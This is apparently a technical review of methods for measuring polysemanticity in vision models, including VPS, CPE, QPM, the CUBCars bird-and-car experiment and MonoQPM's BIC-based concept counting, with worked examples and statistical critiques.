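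CPE was high for all five models on all three datasets: CUB-2011, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, the last two of which have labels for object parts. CFM and MSAE had some of the highest scores. The high scores conflict with user studies in the papers that introduced some of these models, where participants found the concepts largely monosemantic. They also conflict with the sample patches Alshami and colleagues show, which look alike within each concept. The earlier studies aren't fully independent of this comparison, since Bernt Schiele co-wrote both *CBM-Bench* and the papers on DN-CBM and CFM.

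Alshami and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that language describes images coarsely, since one phrase can cover things that look different and some fine visual distinctions have no name. The second is that the threshold used to cut out the relevant region of each image affects the vision-language model's input. The formula is probably another cause. With three words per patch and padding up to 15 atoms, the lobster channel scores 0.70, so we should expect high scores for well-separated concepts.

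### The Visual Polysemanticity Score

As an alternative, Alshami and colleagues propose the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which uses no words. For each concept $c$ they take the 15 images with the highest scores and compute an attribution map for each, which shows how much every position contributed to the concept's score. They also run the image through DINOv2, which gives a list of numbers $\phi_p$ for each position $p$. They average these lists, weighting them by the positive part of the attribution map, and scale the result to length one:

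$$v = \sum_p w_p\, \phi_p, \qquad z = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The weights $w_p$ add up to one, and $z$ is the embedding of the image. If a concept responds to a bird's beak, positions on the beak get most of the weight and the sky behind it gets little. This weighting is an advantage over the patches in Gupta and Kumar's index, which contain most of the photograph.

The next step resembles that index. K-means divides the embeddings into two, three, four, five and six clusters, and the method keeps the highest silhouette score, $s_c^{\star}$. It ignores any division with a cluster below a minimum size. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best silhouette reaches a threshold $\tau$, and the VPS of a model is the share of its concepts that do:

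$$\text{VPS}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\big[s_c^{\star} \geq \tau\big]$$

Suppose a model has four concepts with best silhouettes of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.10, three of the four are polysemantic and the VPS is 75%. At 0.20, the VPS is 25%. Alshami and colleagues therefore plot the score over a range of thresholds instead of choosing a single one.

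The threshold lets VPS classify a concept as monosemantic, which the silhouette alone cannot do. But VPS measures how many of a model's concepts are mixed without counting the meanings in each, so it can't replace the average of 13 with a better one. Averaging the number of clusters that produced each best silhouette would do that.

On CUB-2011, CFM and MSAE had the smallest share of polysemantic concepts. DN-CBM's share was high at low thresholds but much lower at strict ones. SALF-CBM and D-CBM kept a larger share at moderate and high thresholds. At the strictest thresholds, all five models looked mostly monosemantic. Ranking the models by their share of polysemantic concepts fits the earlier user studies better than ranking them by CPE.

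The results depend partly on DINOv2. When Alshami and colleagues replaced it with a version of CLIP or with the first version of DINO, CFM and MSAE still had the lowest scores at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. At higher thresholds some rankings changed, especially on CUB-2011, where small differences between the embeddings of similar birds may determine the order.

For exact figures at a single threshold there is a further test on 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS COCO dataset. With $\tau$ at 0.10, the shares of polysemantic concepts were:

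| Model | VPS |
|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1% |
| D-CBM | 38.1% |
| MSAE | 39.5% |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% |

A silhouette of 0.10 is a weak sign of separate groups, and VPS has no chance baseline showing how often 15 images of a single theme would reach that value. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages. SALF-CBM's high score also provides little evidence about ResNets, because SALF-CBM differs from the other models in both its image network and how it finds concepts.

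### Both scores against human judgement

Alshami and colleagues then compared the two scores with people's judgements. They recruited 45 participants and chose 60 concepts, divided into three groups. Each question showed five highlighted image regions for one concept. The participants agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

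| Score | Rank correlation with human judgement | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| VPS | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| CPE | 0.175 | 0.002 |

Both correlations are positive, so concepts with higher scores tended to look more polysemantic to people. The correlation is moderate for VPS and weak for CPE. Alshami and colleagues call both statistically significant, but the p-values are hard to reconcile with the study's design. If both correlations cover the same 60 concepts, the weaker one cannot have the smaller p-value. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.513 over 60 concepts has a p-value below 0.001, and one of 0.175 has a p-value of about 0.18, which isn't significant. Alshami and colleagues also note that their p-values don't show that VPS is significantly better than CPE.

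The participants saw only five image regions, while both scores use 15 images. If three of the 15 showed a second theme, a random selection of five would miss it about a quarter of the time. Some differences between the participants' judgments and the scores may therefore come from the choice of images.

The weak correlation for CPE doesn't necessarily contradict the 75% agreement that Yu and colleagues found. Their participants compared pairs of image sets with instructions about what to count, and most of the images came from a ResNet's channels. Neither group of researchers asked people how many unrelated things excite a channel of ResNet-152, which is what the average of 13 appears to measure.

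## Forcing birds and cars to share features: the CUBCars experiment

Few of the studies so far had a known answer to check their counts against. Norrenbrock and colleagues came closer to having one by training a single classifier on both bird species and car models, with so few features that many had to be used for both. The classifier is a QPM, whose final layer shows exactly which classes each feature affects.

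### Building a QPM

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, start from a network such as ResNet-50, with 2,048 features after the last layer, and keep only 50 of them. First they train the whole network on the labelled photographs. To the usual training loss they add a Feature Diversity Loss, which pushes features to look at different parts of the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_d \hat{s}^{\,d}_{ij}$$

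Here $\hat{s}^{\,d}_{ij}$ is the share of feature $d$'s map that lies at position $(i,j)$, scaled by how active the feature is and how much it matters to the predicted class. Suppose two features each concentrate on a single position, with a scaled share of 1. The sum is 1 if both are on the bird's head and 2 if one is on the head and the other on the wing, so the loss is lower in the second case.

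According to *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026), the purpose of this loss is to make features represent distinct, independent concepts. But the loss only compares different features within one photograph, so it does not penalize a feature that fires on a gull's wing in one photograph and a car's roof in another.

The second step chooses the 50 features and gives five of them to each class. A solver looks for the choice that maximizes

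$$\sum_{c} (a_c \circ w_c)^{\top} s \;-\; s^{\top} R\, s \;+\; b^{\top} s$$

The list $s$ has a 1 for each feature that stays and a 0 for the rest, and $w_c$ likewise has a 1 for each feature that class $c$ uses. $a_c$ holds the correlation between each feature and class $c$ in the training images. The circle multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards giving a class the features that rise when that class appears. The second penalizes keeping two features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that focus on a small part of the image. No two classes may have the same five features.

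Nothing in this formula discourages unrelated classes from sharing a feature. If a feature correlates with a gull class and a sedan class, assigning it to both improves the objective.

In the last step, Norrenbrock and colleagues freeze the assignment and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes through the data, so that each feature adapts to its classes. Each class's score is then the sum of its five features. With ResNet-50, accuracy is only slightly lower, at 85.1% instead of 86.6% on the 200 bird species of CUB-2011 and 91.8% instead of 92.1% on Stanford Cars. On CUB-2011, each feature is assigned to 20 classes on average.

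### How far the claim about superposition reaches

A network that stores concepts in overlapping directions needs a later layer that can separate them. In the earlier example, the car is at (1, 0), the dog at (0, 1) and the clock at (0.7, 0.7). A dense final layer can detect cars with the weights 1 and −1, which give the car a score of 1, the clock 0 and the dog −1. QPM has no negative or fractional weights, so it cannot subtract one feature from another. Norrenbrock and colleagues base their claim that the final features are free of superposition on this limit.

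The QPM paper makes only the more cautious claim that the assignment "likely prohibits" superposition, and I think that's right. The weights limit how the final layer uses the features, but not how earlier layers produce them. A headlight could raise three of a car's five features at once, while each of the three also responds to something on birds. Headlights would then lie along a direction that overlaps several axes, which is superposition. The diversity loss makes this less likely, because the three features would all peak at the headlight, but it doesn't rule it out.

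The claim also covers only the 50 final features. The layers before them form an ordinary ResNet with positive and negative weights, where superposition can occur. A final feature may be mixed partly because the channels that feed it are already mixed.

### Why one feature takes on gulls and sedans

Suppose the solver has given one feature to four species of gull and three sedans. Whenever a training photograph shows any of the seven, the loss falls if the feature is strongly active. The feature could learn to recognise all seven classes separately:

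$$f_d \propto \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^d} P(y \mid X)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^d$ is the set of classes that use feature $d$. It is easier to learn a few simple things that the classes have in common. If the feature detects pale grey wings and the outline of a four-door car, two concepts cover all seven classes. One concept would be simpler still, and QPM's designers hope for exactly that, but gulls and sedans offer no obvious candidate. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore expect the number of concepts to be far below the number of classes when the classes are similar. The argument explains why mixing pays, but doesn't predict how many concepts a feature will have.

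Mixing also has a cost, because the feature raises the score of all three sedans when the photograph shows a gull. A made-up calculation shows how small this cost is. Let every active feature contribute 3 and every inactive one 0, and let the photograph show a Western Gull with all five of its features active:

| Class | Features shared with the Western Gull | Score | Probability relative to the Western Gull |
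|---|---|---|---|
| Western Gull | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| A similar gull | 4 | 12 | 0.05 |
| A sedan | 1 | 3 | 0.000006 |
| A car with no shared feature | 0 | 0 | 0.0000003 |

If the shared feature stopped firing on sedans, the sedan would move from the third row to the fourth, and the training loss would hardly change. The QPM paper makes the same point more generally, stating that a stray activation matters only when it adds to a class whose score is already high.

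*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a successor to QPM, describes another source of mixing. When two classes share all but one of their features, the training signal falls almost entirely on the feature that separates them. In the table, only the similar gull's score comes close to the Western Gull's. Strengthening a feature that both gulls have raises both scores equally, so training favors the one that only the Western Gull has. This pushes that feature to fire on anything typical of Western Gulls, not just on the trait that sets them apart. In a toy example with three classes, the signal on the separating feature was roughly 4,000 times as strong as on the shared ones.

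This effect probably explains only a small part of the mixing in QPM. On CUB-2011, only 26 pairs of species in a QPM share all but one feature, compared with 120 in a CHiQPM, which creates such pairs on purpose. The effect also adds other parts of the same bird to a feature, which is milder than mixing gulls with sedans.

### One meaning nearby, several overall

If stray activations are harmful only among similar classes, a feature should encode one concept among those classes and several across the whole dataset. The QPM paper hypothesizes that features are "locally monosemantic, while being globally polysemantic". In the gull example, the feature would mean "pale grey wing" when the network distinguishes between birds that share most of their features, and the sedans would appear only when the comparison included a wider range of classes.

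The evidence comes from one feature, and Norrenbrock and colleagues call it anecdotal. Their QPM separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird by a single feature, which appears to detect the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. CUB-2011 records whether people saw a red eye in each photograph, so the researchers could compare the feature's activation with and without one. Between the two cowbirds, a red eye raised the activation by almost four times the feature's average. The difference shrank as they included species that share fewer features with the Bronzed Cowbird, because the feature also responds to other things on those species.

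The large difference between the cowbirds is weaker evidence that the feature detects the red eye than it looks. The solver assigned the feature to the Bronzed Cowbird and not to the other species, so it has to be higher for the Bronzed Cowbird whatever it detects, and nearly all the red eyes in that comparison belong to Bronzed Cowbirds. The individual photographs are better evidence. The feature's map peaks at the eye, and the model can mistake a Bronzed Cowbird for a Shiny one when the red eye isn't visible.

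### Birds and cars in one classifier

In a dataset of only birds, it is hard to tell whether the different things a feature responds to are unrelated. CUBCars makes this easier to judge by combining CUB-2011 with Stanford Cars. It has 396 classes, 14,138 training images and 13,835 test images. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on it with the same settings as for birds alone, so 50 features had to represent nearly twice as many classes, and each feature was used for about 40 of them.

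If colour is the only concept that birds and cars share, as the experiment assumes, a feature used for both can encode a single concept only if it encodes a colour. But a feature that detects white would activate on only some photographs of a given sedan, so it would correlate too weakly with that class to be worth including among its five features. This argument would be weaker for a car model that is red in nearly all its photographs.

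The features mostly did not specialize in either birds or cars. For each feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated the share of pairs of classes using it in which both classes come from the same dataset. The average share was 0.62 for ResNet-50, 0.57 for ResNet-34 and 0.56 for Inception-v3. It would be 1 if every feature served only birds or only cars, and about 0.50 if the solver had assigned features to classes without regard to dataset. A feature used by 30 classes from one dataset and 10 from the other has a share of 0.62, but an average of 0.62 could also come from some features that serve only one dataset and many that serve both equally.

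This mixing is partly caused by the solver, which fixes the assignment before the final round of training, so the network cannot then move the cars to other features. CUBCars is therefore good for producing features that are known to be mixed, but the proportion of such features is weak evidence of how often an ordinary ResNet would combine birds with cars.

### Grouping the classes that share a feature

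To test whether dividing these features improves predictions, Norrenbrock and colleagues first tried a simple baseline based only on classes. Before the solver reduces the network, its dense final layer has 2,048 weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar weights. For each feature, the baseline measures the distances between the weight lists of the classes that use it. It then merges these classes into groups step by step using Ward's method, which picks the merger that adds the least spread within the groups. Each group stands for one concept, and a class can belong to only one group per feature.

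The researcher sets the total number of concepts. To reach an average of two per feature, the baseline starts with 50 features and repeatedly splits whichever one would reduce the spread most, until it has 100 groups. Some features may end up in three or more parts while others stay whole.

For each photograph, the split model finds the highest-scoring class that uses each feature. That class's group keeps the feature's activation, and the other groups get the value the feature has when it detects nothing. In the made-up example, the Western Gull's group keeps the activation of 3, and the sedan's score falls from 3 to 0. The top prediction never changes because the winning class always keeps all five of its features.

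Norrenbrock and colleagues then varied the number of concepts per feature in a ResNet-50 trained on CUBCars and measured fuzziness, a score for how much plausibility the model gives to wrong classes. Lower is better. They calculated it with APS, which reacts strongly to small scores on unlikely classes, and with THR, which reacts much less. Both versions showed a clear minimum at about two concepts per feature.

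Their averages over five training runs for each network make the number two look less firm:

| Network | Version | Unsplit | Two concepts per feature | Three concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | THR | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-50 | APS | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.68 |
| ResNet-34 | THR | 2.04 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-34 | APS | 5.16 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
| Inception-v3 | THR | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.99 |
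| Inception-v3 | APS | 4.79 | 4.20 | 4.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second concept. A third changes little, though it helps ResNet-34 slightly on both versions. Splitting can also do harm. If a photograph shows a tern but the model ranks a gull first, and the two are in different groups, the correct class loses the feature's activation. Such losses become more common as the groups get smaller, which would explain why the curves turn upwards.

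The low point near two is probably due largely to how the dataset was built. With two concepts per feature in ResNet-50, 93% of the class pairs within a group come from the same dataset, up from 62% before splitting, so the first split mainly separates birds from cars. If someone added aircraft as a third part, I would expect the low point to move towards three.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also acknowledge that the baseline has an advantage unrelated to the features. It groups similar classes by design, so the split model takes activation away from classes unlike its top prediction, which are usually wrong anyway. This could lower fuzziness even for a feature that detects a single thing. The baseline also can't determine the number of concepts itself, which is why they developed the automatic count in MonoQPM.

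### Concepts without a name

A feature that fires for both gulls and sedans may track a single concept that people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines form many such concepts. Their best example is from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. These concepts were coherent enough to learn, but a person looking only for familiar ideas could have mistaken them for a jumble.

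Some evidence suggests that a network can represent birds and cars similarly. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied ProtoViT, a vision transformer that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, called prototypes. They replaced its bird prototypes with the most similar pieces of car photographs and retrained it briefly. In one version, accuracy on CUB-2011 fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. When another version identified a Least Auklet, its most important match was between the bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Black wings also matched black car doors.

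Norrenbrock and colleagues assume that birds and cars share no concepts, and in support they cite Baniecki and Biecek, who make the same assumption. Baniecki and Biecek's results also suggest how it could fail, since "small, bright and round" would cover both an eye and a headlight. But the last stage of ProtoViT's training covered only bird species and so didn't teach it to distinguish birds from cars, and Baniecki and Biecek had searched the car photographs for the closest matches. They also warn that people easily read too much into such pairs.

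The way QPM uses its features gives a stronger reply to the objection. Nearly every bird has a visible eye and nearly every car has headlights, so a detector for small, bright, round things would fire for almost all 396 classes. To be useful to QPM, a feature has to be high for, say, 30 particular species and 10 particular car models and low for the rest. It's possible that a single unnamed trait picks out both lists, but two separate traits are a much simpler explanation.

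MonoQPM separates the two datasets in CUBCars perfectly. After its splits, every pair of classes that shares a concept comes from the same dataset, in all three networks. This doesn't establish that the features it split encoded more than one concept. MonoQPM uses the activity of many channels across the network, and photographs of cars and birds differ in almost all of them, so it might separate the two even for a feature that detected one shared trait. The perfect score shows that the method can recover a division we already believe in, but we still believe in that division because of what we know about birds and cars.

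There is no such prior knowledge for features that serve only birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues show two features from CUB-2011 that MonoQPM splits into white water birds and flycatcher-like birds. They note that the feature could be responding to the eye of every bird or to something different in each group, even though the internal activations form two clear clusters. One could test this by covering the eyes in the photographs and measuring the feature again. If the activation fell sharply for both groups, the eye would be the better explanation, and the two clusters would reflect other differences between the birds.

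## How MonoQPM counts the concepts in a feature

Norrenbrock and colleagues designed MonoQPM to count the concepts in each feature using only the trained QPM and its training photographs. The method describes each photograph by the channels active inside the network, reduces that description to a single number, and counts the clusters that the numbers form.

### Recording which channels are active

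For each feature, the procedure starts with the training photographs of the classes that use it. It leaves out any photograph that the model misclassifies, so that wrongly labelled pictures don't distort the result. In CUB-2011, 20 species use each feature on average and each species has about 30 training photographs, so a typical feature has up to 600 photographs.

For every photograph and every channel $j$ in layer $l$, MonoQPM records the fraction of positions that are positive after ReLU:

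$$r^{(l)}_j = \text{mean}_{m,n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(A^{(l)}_{j,m,n} > 0\big)\Big]$$

$A^{(l)}_{j,m,n}$ is the activation at position $(m,n)$. A channel that is active at 49 of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 map has a value of 0.25, regardless of how strong the activations are or where they lie.

The idea behind the count comes from spline theory, a mathematical description of networks built with ReLU. Such a network is a linear function of the pixels as long as the same units stay active. Each pattern of active units therefore corresponds to a region in the space of possible images. Norrenbrock and colleagues hypothesize that the different concepts of one feature lie in different regions, much as different classes do.

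### Choosing the layers

The next decision is how many layers to include. In the last layers, the activations increasingly reflect only which class the network has settled on, and clusters found there would be classes rather than shared concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues choose the cut-off with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of data really occupies:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

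Each singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how widely the photographs spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Four values of 5 give a ratio of 400/100, or 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 169/103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

MonoQPM computes the ratio for each layer, finds the layer where it peaks, and uses the layer with the highest ratio before that peak as the cut-off. If five layers had ratios of 20, 45, 30, 60 and 40, the peak would be at the fourth layer and the cut-off at the second. MonoQPM would then join the records of the first two layers into one list per photograph. Norrenbrock and colleagues call this rule a heuristic. They describe the cut-off as the last maximum before the global one, but their formula selects the layer with the highest earlier ratio, which can be a different layer.

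### From thousands of numbers to one

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the list by keeping only the directions along which the photographs vary most. The number of directions kept is the participation ratio at the cut-off layer, rounded down, which would be 45 in the example.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then reduces these to a single number. Unlike PCA, it uses the class labels. It looks for the direction $w$ along which the averages of the classes lie far apart compared with the spread of photographs within each class:

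$$J(w) = \frac{w^{\top} S_B\, w}{w^{\top} S_W\, w}$$

$S_B$ describes the variation between class averages and $S_W$ the variation within classes. Suppose two classes have averages of 0 and 4 in one direction, with a variance of 16 within each class. In another direction the averages are 0 and 2, and the variance within each class is 0.25. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 4/16, or 0.25, in the first direction and 1/0.25, or 4, in the second. LDA therefore selects the second direction, while PCA would rank the first higher because the data vary more along it.

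Face-recognition researchers have long combined PCA and LDA in this way, using a method called Fisherfaces. With 20 classes, Fisherfaces would keep 19 directions, while MonoQPM keeps only one, which makes the result easy to plot and the clustering fast. However, groups can overlap along a single direction. For example, a feature's photographs might form one group of cars and two groups of birds. If the birds differ from the cars much more than the two bird groups differ from each other, the best single direction may separate birds from cars but merge the two bird groups.

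### Choosing the number of clusters

Each photograph is now a point on a line. MonoQPM fits a Gaussian mixture model to the points, which treats them as draws from $m$ bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, width and share of the photographs. It repeats the fit for different values of $m$, starting at one, and keeps the value with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}(m) = (3m - 1)\ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}(m)$$

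Here $n$ is the number of photographs and $\hat{L}(m)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the best mixture of $m$ clusters fits them. Adding a cluster never worsens the fit, so the first term adds a penalty for each number the model has to estimate. There are $3m - 1$ of these numbers, three for each cluster, less one in total because the clusters' shares must add up to 1.

Take a made-up feature with 600 photographs, half of them centred at −2 and half at 2, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The natural logarithm of 600 is 6.4, and the calculation goes roughly like this:

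| Clusters | Log-likelihood | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,334 | 2 × 6.4 = 12.8 | 2,681 |
| 2 | −1,231 | 5 × 6.4 = 32.0 | 2,494 |
| 3 | −1,229 | 8 × 6.4 = 51.2 | 2,509 |

The second cluster improves the fit by far more than the penalty it adds. The third raises the log-likelihood by only 2, which lowers BIC by 4, but its added penalty raises BIC by 19, so MonoQPM would count two concepts.

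Statisticians usually treat a BIC difference of 10 as very strong evidence for the better model. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that the difference is typically about ten times that threshold when MonoQPM splits a feature, and take this as further evidence of polysemanticity.

### Assigning classes to concepts

The mixture model gives each photograph a probability of belonging to each cluster. MonoQPM averages these probabilities over all photographs of a class, and assigns the class to every concept for which the average reaches a threshold:

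$$\tau = \frac{\beta}{n_c}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

where $n_c$ is the number of concepts found in the feature. With two concepts the threshold is 0.25, and with three it is 0.17.

Suppose four photographs of one species have probabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 of belonging to the first of two clusters. The averages are 0.90 for the first cluster and 0.10 for the second, so the species belongs only to the first concept. If four photographs of another species have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55, so that species belongs to both concepts.

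One feature in a QPM for CUB-2011 splits into a concept for white seabirds, such as the Glaucous-winged Gull, and a concept for sparrows. The Parakeet Auklet, a small seabird, averages 66% for the first and 34% for the second, so MonoQPM assigns it to both. It then keeps the feature's activation whether a gull or a sparrow scores highest. The class-grouping baseline could not represent a class that belongs to both concepts.

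An average of 66% can arise in two ways. Two thirds of the auklet photographs may fall near the gulls and one third near the sparrows, or most may fall between the two clusters. The species clearly shows both concepts only in the first case, but the threshold does not distinguish between the two.

The threshold affects which classes share a concept but not the number of concepts, because BIC has already fixed that. At a β of 0.7, for example, the threshold would be 0.35 and the auklet would belong only with the seabirds, but the feature would still have two concepts. MonoQPM gave better prediction sets than the unsplit QPM at every value of β that Norrenbrock and colleagues tried.

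MonoQPM's concept count can differ from the number of groups that matter for prediction. In one CUBCars feature, it found three concepts, two of them for cars. Every car class that used the feature belonged to both car concepts, so in practice the feature only separated birds from cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest reporting the number of concepts together with the number of concepts each class belongs to. Some concepts in FGVC-Aircraft contain only one class and may be hard to distinguish from a detector for that aircraft.

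### How much the count depends on the design

Norrenbrock and colleagues changed individual steps of the procedure and ran it again on ResNet-50 QPMs. The average number of concepts per feature was:

| Version | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | CUBCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoQPM | 2.58 | 2.38 | 2.64 |
| AIC instead of BIC | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.74 |
| HQIC instead of BIC | 2.85 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| Elbow rule instead of BIC | 2.47 | 2.48 | 2.03 |
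| k-means instead of Gaussian mixtures | 2.36 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| Average activation instead of fraction active | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DINOv3, masked image | 4.18 | 5.08 | 4.33 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.93 | 8.07 | 14.56 |

AIC and HQIC work like BIC but with smaller penalties. For 600 photographs, the penalty per estimated parameter is 6.4 under BIC, 3.7 under HQIC and 2 under AIC, which is why the counts rise in that order. The elbow rule picks the number of clusters after which adding more barely improves the fit. On CUBCars, the average count ranges from 2.03 to 3.74 depending on which of these four rules is used.

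Prediction results don't show which criterion is right, because they barely differ. On CUB-2011, fuzziness under all four criteria is between 1.03 and 1.05 by the THR method and between 1.95 and 1.98 by APS. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the criterion, which is true of its usefulness for prediction. They justify BIC as a principled choice that returns fewer concepts than AIC or HQIC. A cautious count is suitable for showing that polysemanticity exists, but being cautious doesn't make a count of 2.58 more accurate than one of 3.37.

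The input to the procedure matters even more. For the DINOv3 versions, Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced the record of active channels with embeddings from DINOv3, a later version of DINO, and kept the rest of the procedure. When they masked each photograph to leave mainly the part that activated the feature, the average on Stanford Cars was 5.08 concepts per feature, more than twice MonoQPM's 2.38. APS fuzziness was better with the masked images (1.35 compared with 1.47), and THR fuzziness was slightly worse (0.72 compared with 0.69). On CUBCars, the masked images gave 4.33 concepts per feature and slightly better scores on both fuzziness measures.

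They suggest that the successful versions all split the same few features that matter most, and differ in how they treat features whose splitting hardly affects predictions. If so, an average over all 50 features depends largely on the features with the weakest evidence.

The procedure found the most concepts per feature on CUBCars, 14.56, when it used embeddings of whole photographs. Predictions help to rule out this figure, since THR fuzziness rose to 1.64, worse than the 1.31 of the unsplit QPM, probably because these embeddings also reflect the background.

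Two other choices affect the count. Including the last 30% of the network produced more concepts and worse predictions on CUB-2011, as one would expect if the late layers separate classes rather than concepts. Keeping more than one LDA direction also raised the count considerably. It made the prediction sets more efficient but increased the negative log-likelihood, the loss that QPM's training minimizes. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore kept one direction and left open whether some features need more.

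### Clusters that are not bell-shaped

BIC counts the bell curves needed to describe the data, and a single group of photographs may need several. Suppose a feature's 600 photographs are spread evenly along the line from −1 to 1. The best single bell curve has a log-likelihood of about −522, because it predicts too many photographs in the middle and some beyond the ends. Two overlapping curves give about −478. BIC falls from 1,057 to 988, so MonoQPM would count at least two concepts.

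The difference of 69 is well above the usual standard of 10. For a CUBCars feature, which has about 1,400 photographs, the same even spread would give a difference of about 180. The large differences that Norrenbrock and colleagues report are therefore good evidence against a single bell curve, but not necessarily for separate groups.

Statisticians have studied this problem at length. Grün, Malsiner-Walli and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2021), in *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?*, generated points on a line from four known clusters and estimated the number with Gaussian mixtures and BIC, as MonoQPM does. They repeated this on 100 artificial datasets for each setting. When each cluster could have its own width, the estimates were:

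| True shape of the clusters | Points | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 100 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Bell-shaped | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Flat | 100 | 4 | 3–7 |
| Flat | 1,000 | 7 | 5–9 |

With 1,000 points from flat clusters, BIC never gave the right answer. More data made the estimate worse because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of points, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

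In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved a general result of this kind for a Bayesian method that BIC approximates. If the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, the probability of any given number of clusters goes to zero as the data grow, because the estimate keeps rising. They also drew up to 10,000 points from a single Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The estimated number of clusters increased with the sample size, although the true number was one.

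MonoQPM does not ensure that the photographs of one concept form a bell curve. A concept shared by several species may well produce a lopsided or flat cluster, since each species has its own average position on the line. The CUBCars feature with two car concepts could be an example. If two overlapping curves described a single lopsided group of cars, each car class would tend to have photographs under both curves, and the threshold would assign the class to both concepts.

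The dependence on sample size also complicates comparisons between datasets. MonoQPM finds an average of 4.93 concepts per feature in the ImageNet QPM, but each of those features has about 128,000 training photographs, over 200 times as many as a feature in CUB-2011. Each ImageNet feature is also used for about 100 classes instead of 20, so it may really encode more concepts. Counting again with 600 randomly chosen photographs per feature would show how much of the difference comes from the number of photographs.

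The integrated complete likelihood (ICL) is a better-suited criterion because it adds a penalty when clusters overlap. *A probabilistic approach to emission-line galaxy classification* (2017) recommends it for clusters that aren't bell-shaped. For the 600 evenly spread photographs, the penalty would be about 200, which outweighs the gain of 69, so choosing by ICL would give one cluster instead of two. None of the alternatives that Norrenbrock and colleagues tried penalizes overlap.

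Another option is to look for gaps directly. *Statistical Modeling of Univariate Multimodal Data* (Chasani and Likas, 2024) divides points on a line at the valleys between density peaks, and stops when each part has a single peak of any shape. It treats an even spread as one group. Efficient tests for a single peak exist only for one-dimensional data, which is how MonoQPM already represents its photographs.

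### What the class labels add

A different concern with LDA is that it looks for a direction that separates the classes and can find one by chance. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of statistical methods for comparing biological shapes, gives an example with measurements of 100 men and 100 women. The women were divided at random into two groups, so there was no real difference between those groups. LDA, also called canonical variate analysis, gave sensible results with four principal components, but with 100 components the two groups of women appeared clearly different.

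The review recommends at least five to ten times as many cases as variables, so 600 photographs allow at most 60 to 120 principal components. MonoQPM's PCA step reduces the risk, but it uses the participation ratio to set the number of components and doesn't adjust for the number of photographs.

Separating classes by chance doesn't necessarily create clusters. If LDA pushes 20 species apart in no particular pattern, they may form one broad hump instead of separate clusters. When Norrenbrock and colleagues kept more and more of the variance on CUB-2011, the number of clusters eventually fell sharply. One could check for chance effects by computing the LDA direction from half the photographs and counting clusters in the other half.

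A more basic limitation is that the count doesn't use the feature's own activation. The feature affects the count only through its list of classes, which determines the photographs. MonoQPM records channels only from earlier layers and doesn't weight them by how much they contribute to the feature. Two features with the same classes would get the same number of concepts, even if one responded to wings and the other to eyes.

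In this respect MonoQPM is closer to O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering of whole-layer activations than to PURE, and differences in the background can affect its clusters in the same way. The clusters are connected to the feature indirectly, through traces of the feature's concepts that QPM's final round of training may leave in the activity of the earlier layers.

Researchers could test how much these traces matter by giving MonoQPM random lists of 20 bird species that no feature uses and counting the clusters. If the average were again about 2.6, the published figure would reflect how the network groups bird species and provide little information about individual features.

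### Would a feature with one concept count as one?

Unlike the Polysemanticity Index, MonoQPM can return a count of one, because it compares a single cluster with two or more. Norrenbrock and colleagues show three features that it did not split, two from CUB-2011 and one from Stanford Cars.

MonoQPM doesn't test its counting method on features known to hold only one concept. CUBCars can show when the method fails to split a feature, but not when it splits one needlessly, because nobody knows how many concepts the bird half or the car half of a feature should contain. The score for separating birds from cars stays perfect however many parts each half is split into.

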